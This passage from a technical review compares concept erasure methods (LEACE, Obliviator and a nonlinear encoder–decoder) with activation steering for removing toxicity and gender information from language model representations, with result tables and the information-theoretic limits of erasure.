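When LEACE is fitted on balanced data, it centres both classes on $x_1 = 0$, which is the later layer's threshold. Toxic inputs become less likely to cause toxic output, and harmless inputs become more likely to cause it. If the model then receives mostly harmless inputs, toxic output rises from 19% to 50%, as Singh and colleagues feared. But when LEACE is fitted on data that are 5% toxic, both classes end up near the harmless mean with less spread than before, and the result is better than with steering.

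Whether erasure helps or harms therefore depends on the class balance of the fitting data, while steering has the same effect either way.

There is little direct evidence on whether this matters for real text. Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 away from toxicity but did not try erasing it. In their main toxicity tests, Gaintseva and colleagues and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also compare only steering methods. Gaintseva and colleagues tested erasure on generated text about horses, but at the strength that equalises the means, neither erasing horses nor steering them towards motorcycles changed Llama 2's text much.

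### How reliably steering changes generated text

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested several methods on Qwen2.5-7B with prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Its own method uses an encoder $e$, which removes the concept from a hidden state $h$, and a decoder $d$, which rebuilds the state from the result and a chosen concept value. Replacing the whole state at every step would let reconstruction errors build up, so the edit adds only the difference between two reconstructions:

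$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), \text{non-toxic}) - d(e(h), \text{toxic})\big].$$

A nonlinear decoder can move different states in different directions. If the concept value only added a fixed vector to the decoder's output, the bracket would be the same for every state, and the method would reduce to ordinary vector addition.

Stronger edits lower toxicity but make the text less fluent and less related to the prompt. The paper therefore compares the methods at strengths that give similar topicality, the similarity between the continuation and the prompt. ActAdd is the activation addition method from Turner and colleagues.

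| Method and strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean matching, 1.5 | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| ActAdd, 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, 0.5 | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Encoder and decoder, 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| ActAdd, 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, 1.25 | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Encoder and decoder, 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

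All the methods reduced toxicity, and the strongest edits roughly doubled perplexity. The nonlinear method had the best overall balance by a small margin. Compared with mean matching, it lowered toxicity by a further 0.021, with slightly higher perplexity and slightly lower topicality. The table has no error bars, so differences of this size may not be reliable.

On Llama 2, by contrast, Gaintseva and colleagues found that plain steering barely changed toxicity at any strength. Their version of plain steering subtracts a multiple of each input's own component along the mean difference, which can push inputs the wrong way. Suppose the toxic mean is at $-2$ along that direction, the harmless mean is at $-4$, and later layers treat anything above $-3$ as toxic. Subtracting the component once moves every input to $0$, and subtracting it twice moves the means to $2$ and $4$. In both cases, the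 harmless inputs end up counted as toxic. Subtracting the mean difference itself would instead move the toxic mean to $-4$. Gaintseva and colleagues do not test whether this caused their result, but it is one reason not to treat the two edits as interchangeable.

They also measured side effects on MMLU, a set of exam questions unrelated to toxicity, by comparing the model's answers with and without steering. A similarity of 1 means the answers did not change. At strength 5, the similarity was 0.90 with plain steering, 0.94 with MidSteer and 0.95 with LEACE-Switch. Plain steering changed these answers most, though not necessarily for the worse, and changed toxicity least.

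Vector addition has a better record. In Dalili and colleagues' comparison, it lowered toxicity on all four models, though it ruined one model's text. Its reliability also varies with the behaviour. Before steering, a developer can check the two predictors of reliability from the thesis on unreliable steering vectors, which are consistent training pairs and well-separated classes. The developer still has to find a workable strength by looking at the output.

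### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

One way to extend linear erasure is to compute nonlinear features of the representation and linearly erase the concept from those. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this blocks linear classifiers that use these features, but not nonlinear ones. In the first example, the class means of the features $(x, x^2)$ differ only in $x^2$, so LEACE replaces $x^2$ with its average and leaves $x$ unchanged. Squaring $x$ again then recovers the label.

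Obliviator, proposed by Akbari and colleagues, instead tries to make the edited representation statistically independent of the concept. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends the zero-covariance condition behind LEACE. The linear version of HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between the representation and the label, which is zero exactly when the class means are equal. The general version also covers covariances between nonlinear functions of the representation and of the label. If the family of functions is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the representation and the label are independent, in which case no classifier can recover the concept.

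No formula gives the best edit under this criterion. Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to reduce HSIC with the concept and rearranging the encoder's output so that useful information is easier to keep in the next round. The encoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also minimises HSIC, but it preserves information through a different constraint: a decoder must reconstruct the original representation from the encoder's output and the concept value.

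Even a perfect method has to give up some information. Let $X$ be the original representation, $C$ the concept and $Z$ an edited representation independent of $C$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ satisfies

$$I(X;Z) \;\leq\; I(X,C;Z) \;=\; I(C;Z) + I(X;Z \mid C) \;=\; I(X;Z \mid C) \;\leq\; H(X \mid C),$$

since $I(C;Z)$ is zero. Here $H(X \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the concept is known. In the first example with equally common classes, it is half a bit, because class 0 has no uncertainty and class 1 has one bit, the sign. No deterministic edit can keep that half bit. Class 0 has only one value, so its edited version is a constant, and independence requires class 1 to have the same constant. Replacing each 0 with a random sign does reach the limit, at the price of adding noise.

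*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves that its encoder reaches the limit if the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly and $Z$ is exactly independent of $C$. The proof assumes that the representation combines the concept with other content independent of it. The biographies violate this assumption because occupation, which is part of the other content, is associated with gender. The paper acknowledges that erasure and preservation cannot both be perfect when the assumption is violated, and reports a simulation in which small violations cause only small losses. It also notes that training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal conditions.

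Its results on the biographies are nonetheless better than Obliviator's. The table compares occupation accuracy at similar levels of remaining gender information. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without occupation labels, while the new encoder used none. All figures except the 76.3% are approximate:

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy, new encoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
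|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The paper treats 56% as roughly chance, so some gender information clearly remains in the Llama representation. On BERT, the new encoder's occupation accuracy is about four points below the 78% that a refitted classifier achieved after LEACE. This difference is a rough estimate of how much more accuracy is lost by protecting against nonlinear classifiers, since the classifiers were trained separately for each paper.

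Other approaches have different weaknesses. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the data onto fewer dimensions in which the classes have similar distributions. The concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the number of dimensions falls, but the standard version has trouble removing strong linear signals unless it keeps very few dimensions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs an edit that guarantees perfect erasure if the representation takes a finite number of values and their distribution is known. According to the paper, this distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

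*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and neither an eraser nor an auditor could find it with a feasible amount of computation. There is no obvious reason to expect ordinary networks to encrypt concepts, but failed attacks still cannot certify a nonlinear eraser, because they rule out only the classifiers that someone tried. For a linear eraser, comparing the class means is a conclusive test on the data at hand.

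### When a linear edit is enough

Defenders of linear edits reply that networks seem to represent many concepts as directions or linear subspaces. *LEACE* cites interpretability research supporting this and suggests that erasing concepts from deep networks may therefore not require nonlinear methods.

Small neural networks recovered most attributes from the face photographs after LEACE, so matching the means did not remove that information from the representation. A hospital that shares embeddings has to assume that recipients can train such networks, so matching the means offers it little protection.

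The reply is stronger as a claim about what a frozen model uses, because a network trained to find an attribute can use patterns that the original model's layers ignore. Scrubbing part of speech disrupted every language model tested, even though the edits removed only linear information. Holstege and colleagues' experiment also supports the reply. Applying LEACE at the last layer of a frozen Llama model nearly eliminated the effect of occupational stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". The last layer favours a linear edit because only the output layer follows it. After a single edit at an earlier layer, more layers remain that could rebuild the concept.

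*LEACE* proposes scrubbing a concept throughout training so that a network never learns to depend on it, but warns that gradient descent might get around the constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way. The paper leaves testing this to future work.
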